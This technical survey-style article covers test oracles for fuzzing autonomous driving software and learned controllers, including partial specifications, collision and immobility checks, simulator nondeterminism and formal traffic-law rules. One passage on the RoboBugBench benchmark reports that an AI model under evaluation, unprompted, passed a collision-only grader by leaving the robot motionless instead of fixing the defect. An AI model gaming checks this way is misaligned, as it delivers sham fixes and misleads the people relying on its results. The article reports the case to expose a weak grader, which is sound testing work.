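# Test oracles for fuzzing autonomous systems when specifications are partial

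## What a test oracle decides, and how rules can be incomplete

In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer generates many test inputs, mostly by randomly changing earlier ones, and runs the software on each to try to make it fail. In an early, much-cited 1990 study of UNIX utilities, failures were easy to recognise because the utility crashed or hung. Researchers have since applied fuzzing to driving software in simulators, and to controllers that learned by trial and error to land a spacecraft or keep a robot on its feet. Runs of these systems are long, and much of what can go wrong in them involves no crash of any kind. After every run, something still has to decide whether the system behaved correctly. Software engineers call this a *test oracle*, or just an oracle.

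An oracle needs rules to reach a verdict on a run. For driving and for learned controllers, the available rules usually form a *partial specification*, meaning they determine the right verdict for only some runs.

### The oracle problem

Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure for telling a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of making that distinction for a given input and the system's response to it. Elaine Weyuker described a partial remedy, the pseudo-oracle, in a 1982 article on what she called non-testable programs. A pseudo-oracle is a separately written program that takes the same input, and the tester investigates any disagreement between the two programs. This works well enough for a program that computes square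 roots but less well for driving, because two competent drivers can do different things in the same place and both be right.

Oracles for learned controllers can be incomplete too. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft that starts high up with little fuel, and an oracle that checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. This oracle is reasonable, but it also passes a craft that hovers needlessly for a minute before landing. Whether the hovering is a fault depends on what the craft was meant to do.

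Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge each test result. Barr and colleagues call this effort the human oracle cost. Fuzzing increases it very quickly, because each extra test takes little machine time but still needs someone's attention. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) fuzzed controllers for five simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and flagged an average of 2,518 cases per task in which a second controller earned a higher score. At five minutes a case, one person would need about 210 hours per task to review the flagged runs alone. He, Shi and colleagues rule out expert inspection at this scale.

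Some test generators get round the problem by recording what the program does now and treating any later change as a fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) lists EvoSuite and Randoop, two well-known tools for ordinary code, as examples, and points out that the method assumes the present code is correct. If a controller's correctness is in doubt, the method assumes what the tests are supposed to check. According to the same paper, generating test inputs has become practical, but specifying intended behaviour remains a fundamental challenge.

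Research on driving systems shows a similar imbalance. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature together with 21 practitioners at a car maker, and they list the lack of established acceptance criteria as one reason these systems are hard to test. Yet all 16 studies they selected on how to test end-to-end driving systems were mainly about generating critical scenarios.

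### One turn of the fuzzing loop

In a hypothetical example, a car drives along a road with one lane in each direction, a solid line down the middle and a guard rail on the right. A stalled truck fills the lane ahead, and cars occasionally come the other way. The car that the software under test controls is the *ego vehicle*, and the whole arrangement of road, route, weather and other road users is a *scenario*.

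The fuzzer starts with a *seed*, a scenario it already has, such as a truck 60 metres ahead on a dry road with the oncoming lane empty. It applies a *mutation*, such as adding an oncoming car that arrives after four seconds, and runs the result in *simulation*. In the general workflow described in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021), the simulator sends sensor data to the driving software at each time step, the software returns control commands, and the simulator calculates where everything is next. The record of positions, speeds and commands is the *trace*. The oracle takes the trace and returns a *verdict*, which in driving fuzzers is often just a label. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses four: collision, red-light violation, lane invasion and stuck. The fuzzer then uses the result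 as *feedback* to decide whether to keep the mutated scenario as a seed and how soon to mutate it again. The loop repeats until the time budget runs out.

In some designs, the feedback that guides the fuzzer depends on the oracle's verdicts. The fuzzer in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) favours scenarios that are critical, add to the variety of violations found so far, or make the testing more thorough. A wrong verdict can then add a bad entry to the report and may also steer the search towards similar runs. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, by contrast, Eniser, Gros and colleagues call the oracle only after the fuzzer has finished building a varied pool of test states, so a wrong verdict doesn't affect which states the fuzzer collects.

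### Policies, failure conditions and bugs

Work on learned controllers describes all this as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of initial states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the truck example, a state would list the position and speed of every vehicle and the grip of the road. A *policy*, written π, is a function that maps each state to an action. It is usually a neural network trained to earn a high total of numerical rewards.

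The tester then supplies a *failure condition* φ, a property that a state either has or lacks, such as "the ego vehicle touches another object". A run fails if any of its states satisfies φ. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) describes the usual oracle in two steps. The first executes the policy from the test state to get a trajectory, and the second applies a criterion that maps that trajectory to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure.

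What does a 1 tell the tester about the policy? Possibly nothing. Betten and colleagues note that a test which cannot be solved carries no information about the policy's quality, and a fuzzer that mutates states at random will produce such tests. Eniser and colleagues deal with this by means of two probabilities. Pφ(π,s) is the probability that a run of policy π from state s fails. P∗φ(s) is the lowest such probability that any policy achieves from s. The state s is a *bug* in π when

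Pφ(π,s) > P∗φ(s).

A bug here is a state from which the policy fails more often than it had to. If no policy could avoid crashing from some state, then a policy that crashes there every time doesn't have a bug there.

The truck example shows how the two quantities can differ. The ego vehicle is 20 metres behind the truck at 50 km/h, an oncoming car blocks the other lane, and braking is the only way to avoid a crash. Suppose the simulator picks the road condition at random: dry with probability 0.5, damp with probability 0.2, and wet with probability 0.3. Full braking at 7, 5.5 or 4 metres per second squared stops the car in about 14, 18 or 24 metres respectively. A policy that brakes at once therefore fails only on the wet road, and no policy can do better, so P∗φ(s) is 0.3. A policy that waits 0.3 seconds travels about 4 metres before braking, which leaves it 16 metres to stop, so it also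 fails on the damp road. Its Pφ is 0.5, higher than P∗φ(s), so the state is a bug. But three in five of its crashes from this state happen on a wet road, where no policy could have stopped in time.

A single crash therefore doesn't show whether the state is a bug, even when it is one. Eniser and colleagues define a second kind of bug for single runs. They fix the simulator's random seed, which fixes all its random choices, and call a failed run a *seed-bug* if some other policy would have succeeded under the same seed. The late braker's crash on the damp road is a seed-bug, but its crash on the wet road isn't. Seed-bugs are quicker to check for, but the check is only approximate because a decision that leads to failure under one seed may lead to success under others.

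The definition is hard to use directly because it requires P∗φ. The tester can estimate Pφ by running the policy many times from the same state and counting how often φ occurs; Eniser and colleagues used 50 runs. But P∗φ is a minimum over all policies, and finding it means solving the decision problem that the policy was supposed to solve. In theory this takes time polynomial in the number of states, but *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) stresses that the result holds only for flat representations, which list every state explicitly. Ten vehicles with 100 possible positions and 20 possible speeds each give about 10³³ states. If positions and speeds are real-valued, the states can't be listed at all. Many testers also have only a simulator, which gives them one sampled outcome at a time and no table of probabilities.

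Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy* (2022), use the term "bug confirmation problem" for the task of deciding whether a state really is a bug, and approach it through bounds on what is achievable. Confirming a bug requires only one policy that does better from the same state, which is easier than showing that no such policy exists. Eniser and colleagues could compute exact verdicts in just one of their three test environments, a simplified highway game. In another, a lunar lander, they searched for solutions from the states where their trained policy had failed. At least half of those failures were unavoidable, so an oracle that reported every crash as a fault would have been wrong about at least half of them.

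The meaning of "bug" varies across the literature. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann work in classical planning and define a bug as a state from which the policy's plan is sub-optimal, whether or not anything fails. They too describe oracle design as a major challenge.

### Four kinds of incompleteness

In the inequality above, we assumed that φ captures everything that is bad, but it often captures only part of it. In the truck example, the oracle might have three rules: do not collide, do not cross the solid line, and keep a safe distance. These sensible-looking rules are incomplete in four ways.

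Suppose the ego vehicle stops five metres behind the truck and stays there until the simulation ends. It hits nothing, crosses no lines, and keeps an acceptable distance. This is good driving for twenty seconds, but not for an hour when the oncoming lane is empty. The oracle still passes the run because no rule covers the behaviour. The formal definition of a bug doesn't catch it either, since a car that never moves has a collision probability of zero, and no policy can have a lower one.

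Testers have run into this gap in practice. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for the automatic repair of robot software, at first graded ten of its fifteen tasks only on whether the robot avoided collisions. Its developers predicted that a sham repair would pass if it suppressed the crash without fixing the defect, and then tried one. A robot "repaired" this way effectively did not move, travelling 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. An AI model under evaluation used the same strategy, unprompted, in all five episodes.

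A rule against getting stuck would still be incomplete without a threshold specifying how long the car must be stopped before it counts as stuck. "Keep a safe distance" has the same problem. Five metres is ample behind a stationary truck when the ego vehicle is stationary too, but far too little at 50 km/h. If the car passes the truck at walking pace with 40 centimetres to spare, an oracle that requires one metre reports a violation, while one that requires 20 centimetres reports a pass. Formal rule languages can return a robustness value, which measures how far a run is from breaking a rule, but someone still has to choose the limit used in that measurement.

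*Conflicts and unstated exceptions* are harder to spot. Suppose a fourth rule requires the ego vehicle not to hold up traffic, and a queue has formed behind it. Staying put breaks this rule and passing the truck breaks the line rule, but the oracle can at least detect the conflict. It can miss an unstated exception entirely. Whoever wrote the line rule may have been thinking of drivers overtaking moving cars and never considered a lane completely blocked by a dead truck. If the ego vehicle waits for a long gap, crosses slowly and pulls back in, the oracle reports a plain violation, and nothing in the trace marks the case as doubtful.

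The last rule, against collisions, seems the clearest. It has a definite threshold and nobody disputes it, but it does not separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. If a mutation puts the ego vehicle 10 metres behind the truck at 50 km/h with an oncoming car alongside, every policy crashes, because the ego vehicle needs 14 metres to stop even on a dry road. From 40 metres, an attentive policy stops in any weather the simulator offers, so a crash is avoidable, but it gets the same "collision" label. Cao and colleagues make the related point that the label records a symptom, and two collisions can arise from quite different interactions. A collision can also be avoidable without being the ego vehicle's fault, and Zhong and colleagues argue that a driving system meant to be safer than people should avoid those collisions too.

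Unlike the other gaps, avoidability is a problem that better algorithms can help solve, because P∗φ(s) has a definite value once φ and the simulator are fixed, even if that value is hard to compute. Computation cannot determine how many centimetres count as safe, or whether the line rule was meant to apply to stalled trucks. Either a person has to decide these questions or the oracle has to work without the answers. For example, it can check a metamorphic relation, which specifies how the results of two related runs should compare without specifying what either result should be.

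### False alarms and missed faults

An oracle with incomplete rules can make two kinds of error. It raises a *false alarm* when it reports a fault that isn't there. If the line rule has an exception for blocked lanes, the report against the careful driver who crossed is a false alarm, and so is a fault report against the policy for the crash from 10 metres. A *missed fault* is a run that the oracle passes even though the system behaved wrongly, such as the hour spent behind the truck.

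Rewriting a rule to fix one kind of error tends to introduce the other. Suppose the tester adds an exception that lets the ego vehicle cross the line whenever its lane is blocked. The careful driver now passes the test, but so does a car that swings out in front of oncoming traffic and forces another driver to brake hard, as long as there is no collision and the gap stays above the tester's chosen minimum.

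Barr and colleagues formalize these errors using a ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, which they concede is unknowable in all but trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, so it misses no faults, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, so it raises no false alarms. (The terms may seem reversed to readers who know them from bug-finding tools, where a positive answer means "fault" rather than "correct".) Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects every run is sound and one that accepts every run is complete, but in general no oracle has both.

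Their definition makes an oracle a *partial* function, which need not return a verdict for every run. The tester could therefore have the oracle withhold its verdict whenever the ego vehicle crosses the line beside a stationary obstacle. That would prevent false alarms about such crossings, but a person would have to inspect every one of them.

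## Checks for crashes and other fixed failure conditions

The simplest oracles always give a verdict. They compare something the simulator already reports, such as contact between two objects or the speed of the ego vehicle, with a limit set before testing. These checks need little compute, and few people dispute that a collision is bad. The difficulties lie in the limits, the simulator's reports, and the information that a label omits.

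### Driving checks

In 2020, Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, against two constraints. The ego vehicle had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and yield to any vehicle with the right of way. Breaking either one counted as a violation only if it led to a crash, so in practice a collision check decided the verdict. Distance guided the search instead, through a quantity called the safety potential:

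δ = d_safe − d_stop.

Here d_safe is how far the vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it travels before stopping under the hardest comfortable braking. The fuzzer calculated δ four times a second and favoured scenarios in which it fell lowest. If the ego vehicle is 20 metres behind the stalled truck at 50 km/h, and comfortable braking is limited to 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres to stop and δ is −12. Full braking on a dry road would still stop it in 14 metres, so a negative δ isn't a failure, though it makes the scenario worth mutating.

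Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) added more checks in DriveFuzz, the fuzzer described in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*. It runs in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, and tests two driving systems: Autoware, which car makers use, and Behavior Agent, which comes with CARLA. DriveFuzz checks every frame for collisions, immobility and three traffic infractions. Kim and colleagues chose these infractions because of their role in fatal US accidents in 2018, where speeding was a factor in about 30%, lane invasion in 8.5% and running red lights in 4%.

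Some testers also count near misses as failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on distance and on time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed.

| Check | What the oracle reads | Limit | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Collision sensor on the ego vehicle | Any contact | Kim and colleagues |
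| Lane invasion | CARLA's lane sensor | Crossing into another lane | Traffic rules |
| Red light | State of the light, position of the car | Passing on red | Traffic rules |
| Speeding | Speed of the car | Speed limit of the road | Traffic rules |
| Immobility | Time without moving, except at legitimate stops | 60 seconds | Kim and colleagues |
| Too close to a pedestrian | Distance while the car is moving | 1 metre | Sorokin and colleagues |
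| Dangerous cut-in | Time to collision | 0.5 seconds | Sorokin and colleagues, citing earlier work |

Limits taken from traffic rules have exceptions that the rules don't state. Kim and colleagues mention one, crossing the line to get around a blocked lane. They made their oracles configurable for this reason, so the tester has to write the exception.

The collision check passes a car that waits forever behind the truck, so the immobility check has to catch it. The result depends on the 60-second limit. A careful driver who waits 70 seconds for a gap in the oncoming traffic fails, unless the tester counts waiting behind a broken-down truck as a legitimate stop. A car that would never have moved passes if the simulation ends after 50 seconds. If the timer restarts whenever the car moves, a car can pass a run of any length by creeping forward a few centimetres every 59 seconds. A five-minute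 limit would pass the careful driver, but the check would then work only in simulations longer than five minutes.

The exact time limit mattered less for the faults that Kim and colleagues found this way. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited for a green light that never came. At the foot of a steep hill, Autoware mistook the flat road ahead for an obstacle and did not move. A limit of 30 seconds or five minutes would have caught both faults, given a long enough run. The limit determines whether a long wait that eventually ends counts as a failure.

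### Falls, timeouts and total reward

Tests of learned controllers use the same kind of check. Gymnasium, an open-source library with many standard reinforcement learning tasks, includes a one-legged hopping robot. By default, a run counts as a fall and ends when the robot's torso drops below 0.7 metres or leans more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The task's designers chose both numbers. A robot leaning 12 degrees may be about to recover, but the run stops there, so the trace doesn't show whether it would have.

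A timeout check uses only the step count, and whether a timeout is a failure depends on the task. In Gymnasium's task of balancing a pole on a cart, lasting all 500 steps is the best possible result. In its task where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, reaching the 200-step limit means the car never got out.

To judge runs by total reward, a tester has to choose a pass mark. The pole task gives one point per step, and Gymnasium lists 475 as the score at which the task counts as solved. A tester who uses 475 as the pass mark for single runs will pass a controller that drops the pole at step 480, although a check for falls would fail it.

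The total score can also reveal problems that a fixed failure condition misses. Gymnasium's lunar lander runs at 50 frames a second and deducts 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires. A lander that hovers for ten seconds with the engine firing half the time loses 75 points, which would reduce a score of 250 to 175, below the library's pass mark of 200. The needless hovering that Gross and colleagues describe would therefore show up in the score. But 175 might also be the best score that any policy could reach from a difficult starting position, and the pass mark doesn't adjust for the starting position.

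### How DriveFuzz searches

Each DriveFuzz seed is a starting point and a destination on a CARLA map. Kim and colleagues prepared 40 seeds and first ran each in sunshine, with no traffic, to confirm that the driving system could complete the trip. In each cycle, the fuzzer adds one vehicle, pedestrian or slippery puddle, mutates the new element or the weather several times, and simulates every version. If a version causes a violation, the fuzzer ends the run and reports it. Otherwise, it keeps the version with the worst driving and starts another cycle by adding a new element.

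The fuzzer does part of the oracle's job before any run starts by limiting what can happen to the ego vehicle. Kim and colleagues cap the speed of other vehicles (at 20 mph, for example) and of pedestrians (at 6 mph), and keep everyone's starting positions a few metres apart, to try to exclude crashes in which the ego vehicle isn't at fault. These limits can't exclude all such crashes. In four of the reported bugs, a reckless vehicle hits the ego vehicle from the side or from behind. Kim and colleagues count these as missing features because the software had detected the other vehicle and didn't try to get away, but a collision sensor can't show whether trying would have worked.

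The measure of bad driving is a score:

score = −(#ha + #hb + #ht + #os + #us + c/md).

The first five terms count frames with hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turning, oversteer (the car turns more than the driver steers) and understeer (it turns less). The last term divides an adjustable constant, c, by md, the smallest distance to any other road user. For acceleration and braking, Kim and colleagues set the limit at 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity, the top of the range that the US road-safety agency had used. They chose the limits for turning and skidding by experiment and weighted all the events equally.

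This score guides the search but doesn't determine whether a test fails. That is appropriate because even an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian's life lowers the score. The score also steers the search away from timid driving. With c set to 1, the car that stops gently five metres behind the truck scores −0.2, while a car that brakes hard for ten frames scores below −10, so DriveFuzz will keep the second scenario and drop the first. The oracle therefore misses a car that waits too long but less than 60 seconds, and DriveFuzz doesn't test that behaviour further.

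DriveFuzz's feedback score helps it find the violations that the score targets. In six-hour runs on Autoware, repeated three times, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 misbehaviours with the score and 10 without it. All 19 came from the same three bugs, so the experiment shows that the score leads to more misbehaviours, but not that it helps find more bugs.

### Faults in the detectors

Kim and colleagues tested their oracles by injecting errors that should trigger them. They created 100 scenarios for each of five misbehaviours. To cause these, they had a fast vehicle drive straight into the ego vehicle at 100 different locations, set the ego vehicle's target speed above the limit, disabled its detection of traffic lights, switched off its control module, or forced it to steer left. The oracles caught 496 of the 500 misbehaviours. Kim and colleagues traced the four misses, all lane invasions,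 to a known problem in CARLA's lane sensor. They found no false alarms on manual inspection.

These are blatant errors. A car with no control module stays still whatever the time limit, so the test confirms that the checks work in obvious cases but has little bearing on borderline ones.

Even the collision signal is less reliable than the perfect score suggests. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searches for crashes that CARLA's collision detector fails to report. Its oracle calculates how far the three-dimensional boxes around the ego vehicle and the other object overlap. If the overlap reaches a threshold and the detector has reported nothing, the oracle records an ignored collision. The fuzzer starts from scenarios that are certain to end in a crash, then changes the distance, speed and angle in small steps.

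In 36 hours it found 473 ignored collisions of ten types. In one type, the ego vehicle hits a bicycle from behind and sends it flying, but CARLA reports no contact. DriveFuzz, fitted with the same oracle, found 12 ignored collisions of three types in the same time. The oracle could flag false collisions, because the overlap threshold is also a chosen value and a box around a bicycle contains a lot of empty space, but CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases.

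The 473 cases can't be used to estimate how often the detector fails in ordinary testing, because the fuzzer searched specifically for such failures. In lane-change scenes, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.45% when the ego vehicle struck the other car squarely to nearly 15% at the steepest angles. The injected collisions in the DriveFuzz test differed in location, but in all of them a vehicle drove directly at the ego vehicle, so a detector that passed that test could still miss many sideswipes.

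Simulators cause false alarms too. Three of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found were in CARLA itself. In one, Autoware kept steering further left through a turn, but CARLA didn't apply the commands properly and the car ran into a building. In another, CARLA's map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a valid lane, and the car got stuck behind them. The oracles correctly detected the crash and the stoppage, but only debugging showed that the driving system hadn't caused them.

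### What a label covers

Cao and colleagues audited DriveFuzz's labels from 1,000 runs, 169 of which it had flagged. Manual review found the wrong set of labels in 13 flagged runs (about 8%) and marked another 19 (about 11%) as uncertain. A run with a real collision and a spurious lane invasion would count as wrongly labeled, so a wrong set of labels isn't necessarily a false alarm. The figures cover only flagged runs, so they don't show how many faults DriveFuzz missed in the other 831.

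The 169 runs had 150 labels for red lights, 76 for lane invasion, 23 for collision and 10 for getting stuck. One fault can produce many labels, so these are not counts of separate faults. Kim and colleagues had already found that Autoware sometimes detects a traffic light but fails to tag it as one, and so doesn't respond to it. A single fault like that could account for a large share of the 150 red-light labels.

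One label can also cover several mechanisms. A collision may happen because the planner misjudged a gap, the perception software missed a vehicle, or the car skidded on a puddle. Li and colleagues sorted 59 crashes from 200 hours of fuzzing into five types. In one, Apollo failed to anticipate an overtaking car cutting in, and in another it drifted between two lanes while trying to pass two slower vehicles. Repairing the first fault would not fix the second. A single fault can also produce different labels. When Behavior Agent misses a point on its route, it attempts impossible manoeuvres to get back there, which end in a collision or a lane invasion depending on the surroundings.

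Cao and colleagues tested how reliably a failure label indicates the mechanism behind it. They used language models to write 180 variations on 30 of the flagged runs, each intended to reproduce the original failure under changed conditions. Ninety-four triggered an oracle, but reviewers could confirm the original mechanism in only 65. A developer who checks a fix by watching for the label to reappear can therefore be misled.

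The absence of a label is also poor evidence of good driving. In the full set of 360 variations, 182 ran without triggering a label, but only 19 of those reached their destination. Another 143 left incomplete records, ten hung, and ten failed because the simulator couldn't place a vehicle.

### Runs that do not repeat

A verdict is also less useful if rerunning the same scenario can change it. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that CARLA's results varied significantly between tests with identical starting conditions and events. Collisions between road users and heavy computer load contributed most to the variation. Both are common in fuzzing, which looks for collisions and often runs several simulations at once to save time. The third CARLA bug in the DriveFuzz study was an occasional inconsistency of this kind.

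How often this changes the verdict depends partly on the oracle. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1% and 5% of tests gave inconsistent results, depending on the definition of a failing test, and discarded them. Doing the same in a fuzzing campaign would lose useful tests, because scenarios close to the limit are the most likely to give inconsistent results and are also the ones fuzzing is meant to find.

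Repeating each run is the obvious remedy, and *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) concludes that the effect of a given CARLA configuration can only be studied statistically, over multiple runs. If a scenario ends in a crash one time in ten, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. At DriveFuzz's average of 150 seconds per run, those 29 runs take more than an hour for a single scenario.

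Non-repeatable runs are a particular problem for seed-bugs, which Eniser and colleagues define by fixing every random choice in the simulator. If runs with the same seed can differ, luck alone may explain why a second policy succeeds where the first failed. The variation can also come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift-dispatching system that makes different decisions on identical inputs, even in a fully deterministic simulator, because it assigns lifts by randomised search.

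Switching simulators can also change the verdict. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping software stays in its lane in one simulator and leaves it in two others. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one. The simulators agreed on pass or fail in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of that agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. They also reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simplified simulator, and in the detailed one 20% failed in an emergency-braking task and 16% in a highway task.

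### Checks inside the driving software

All the oracles described so far check the car's behaviour from outside. Many driving systems consist of separate modules: perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Moussa argues in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems Through Blind-Spot Guided Fuzzing* that subtle violations may go undetected when the tester cannot see these modules' internal states. For example, if perception misses a pedestrian hidden by a bus but the pedestrian stops at the kerb, there is no collision, so a collision check does not detect the error.

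A module-level oracle compares what a module produced with what it should have produced. *MoDitector* (2025) uses one to identify which module caused a safety violation. To check the result, it reruns the scenario and replaces the module's output with a perfect one from the moment of the module's first error. For perception, the perfect output is the true positions of objects, taken from CARLA. If the violation disappears, the oracle probably identified the right module. Violations disappeared in 89.2% of cases attributed to perception, 89.3% for prediction, and 100% for both planning and control.

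The two perfect scores are the weaker evidence because the replacement for planning and control makes the safest possible decisions, and a car that switches to those will avoid most crashes, whatever caused the danger. Two modules can also jointly cause a crash. In one of the Autoware bugs, perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner did not account for the car's width, so the corner of the bumper hit the obstacle during a turn. Correcting either module might have prevented the crash.

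An oracle that looks inside the software can check perception without further specification, because the simulator holds the true position of every object. But when a car is stopped behind a stalled truck, the simulator has no correct plan to compare with the planner's decision to wait, so the tester still needs a rule for when the car should go before calling that decision an error.

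## Traffic laws and requirements written as formal rules

Traffic law already contains many of the rules that a collision check lacks, such as when to stop, when to give way and how to overtake. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that runs the red light at every junction and happens to hit nothing. An oracle that checks only for collisions and arrival at the destination would pass it. But a program can't apply legal text to a trace, so someone first has to rewrite the law in a form a computer can evaluate. Most of this work uses *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time.

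### Always, eventually, until

A temporal formula starts from conditions that are true or false at a single moment, such as "the speed is at most 60 km/h" or "the light is red". The words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine them as in ordinary reasoning. Three more operators deal with time:

- *Always* p, written G p, is true if p holds at every moment from now on.
- *Eventually* p, written F p, is true if p holds at one or more moments from now on.
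- p *until* q, written p U q, is true if q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it.

An operator can carry a time window, so F[0,60] p means that p holds at some moment in the next 60 seconds. Operators can also nest. The 60-second immobility check from DriveFuzz becomes

G(stopped → F[0,60] moving),

where the arrow stands for "if … then". At every moment of the run, if the ego vehicle is standing still, it has to move within a minute. A red-light rule needs "until": if the light is red and the car has reached the line, its speed stays at zero until the light turns green.

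### Robustness values

When the conditions compare measured quantities with limits, a formula can give a number as well as a verdict. The robustness value of the condition v ≤ c is

c − v,

which is positive inside the limit and negative beyond it. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" works like a long "and" over every moment, so it takes the minimum, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "If p then q" means the same as "not p, or q", so its value is the larger of p's value with the sign reversed and q's value.

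Suppose the speed limit is 60 km/h and the trace records three speeds: 52, 58 and 61 km/h. Subtracting each speed from the limit gives 8, 2 and −1. The score for "always at most 60" is the minimum, −1, so the car broke the rule by 1 km/h at its worst moment. The score for "eventually at most 60" is the maximum, 8.

Without the last reading, the run would pass with a value of 2. A run with a top speed of 45 would also pass, with a value of 15. A pass/fail oracle gives both runs the same result, but a fuzzer that uses the values will mutate the first, because a smaller change may push it over the limit.

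In *Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues search this way with AVUnit, a framework for testing driving software against rules that the user writes. In each round, the fuzzer simulates 20 scenarios and sorts them by robustness. To choose a parent for the next round, it draws one scenario from the lower-scoring half and one from the whole set, then keeps whichever scored lower. It swaps features such as vehicle speeds between parents and randomly changes positions, speeds and weather.

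A formula's score is less useful to the fuzzer when the formula combines rules about different things. Zhou and colleagues tested Apollo against a formula that required the car to always stay at least 0.5 metres from other vehicles and eventually come within 2 metres of its destination. The gap between two vehicles can't fall below zero, so the lowest possible score on the first requirement is −0.5. A car that never gets closer than 40 metres to its destination scores −38 on the second. Joining the requirements with "and" takes the lower score, so a car that crashes 40 metres short and a car that stops there for no reason both score −38. Both violate the formula, but the score reflects only their distance from the destination. A search guided by this score will prefer scenarios that stop the car early to scenarios that nearly cause a crash.

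### One article of Chinese law

LawBreaker tests Apollo against the traffic regulations of China, where Apollo was developed. Its formulas describe conditions from the driver's point of view, such as "the traffic light ahead is yellow" or "a pedestrian with priority is ahead". The same formula therefore works on any map, whereas in AVUnit the tester must name a specific traffic light.

Article 38 of the regulations deals with traffic lights. Its clause on yellow lights allows vehicles that have crossed the stop line to continue. Sun and colleagues turn this into two rules, both of which must always hold:

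- If the light is yellow and the car has reached the stop line, its speed exceeds 0.5 km/h at some point in the next two time steps.
- If the light is yellow and the stop line is within 3.5 metres but the car hasn't reached it, its speed falls below 0.5 km/h at some point in the next three time steps.

Suppose the light turns yellow when the car is at the line, and its speed at that moment and the next two steps is 0, 0 and 0.3 km/h. The values for "speed above 0.5" are −0.5, −0.5 and −0.2. "Eventually" takes the largest, −0.2, which is negative, so the car broke the first rule by moving too slowly. If its speed in the last step had been 0.6 km/h, it would have passed with a value of 0.1.

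None of these numbers comes from Article 38. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the law doesn't specify how quickly the car should move, and they let the user change the two-step window. The formula also turns a permission into a duty, since the article allows the car to continue but doesn't require it to. Their rules for green lights and for turning right on red make the same change, so a car that legally waits for a green light before turning right violates the formula.

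The second rule is sometimes impossible to obey. If the light turns yellow when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 3 metres from the line, the car can't stop in time, whatever its driving software does.

The invented duty to move turned out to be useful. In one scenario, a stationary vehicle blocked Apollo's lane at a junction, and Apollo stayed where it was after the light turned green. This is the stalled truck case with a traffic light added, and the run violates the green-light formula. Whether Apollo broke the law is debatable, but a tester would want to know about the behavior.

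### Counting the ways to break a law

A car can break the yellow-light rules by hesitating at the line or by rushing towards it, and the two faults probably need different repairs. LawBreaker therefore splits each formula into the separate ways of violating it. For example, "always, if a or b then c" can be violated at a moment when a holds without c, or when b holds without c. The fuzzer scores every run only on the ways it hasn't found yet, so it keeps searching for new ones. A higher score means the run came closer to a violation, and a score of zero or more means it broke the law. A car that reaches 85 km/h where the law requires less than 80 scores +5.

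Sun and colleagues call this specification coverage, and they count 82 ways to break the laws they tested. In runs of 420 tests, LawBreaker's guided search found between 16 and 25 of them on average, depending on the scenario and the version of Apollo. Random generation found between 15 and 24. LawBreaker found more in all six comparisons, but by fewer than five each time. Some of the 82 may be impossible to trigger in a given scenario.

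Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws that Sun and colleagues could test, counting numbered sub-rules separately. They reran the tests behind each problem at least three times to check that it recurred. In 173 tests, Apollo broke a law and there was an accident. Sun and colleagues describe these violations as causing the accidents, but they link a violation to an accident whenever both occur in the same run. A car that fails to signal and then hits a bus for some other reason would be counted.

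### Vague terms

Sun and colleagues considered 60 traffic laws relevant and could write formulas for 57 of them. The other three were too vague, including one that tells drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff. Only 24 of the 57 were testable, mostly because of limits in the simulator, whose maps had no railway crossings or traffic lights with arrows, for example.

Many of the formulas contain a choice made by their writers, so a count of 57 out of 60 makes the law seem more precise than it is. Article 42 requires drivers to pass a flashing yellow light "after confirming safety", and Sun and colleagues had to decide what counts as confirming it. They suggest that users add a condition about pedestrians if they want one. The formulas' building blocks also contain choices. For example, a pedestrian on a crossing counts as "ahead" only within five metres of the car, which a car at 50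 km/h covers in less than 0.4 seconds.

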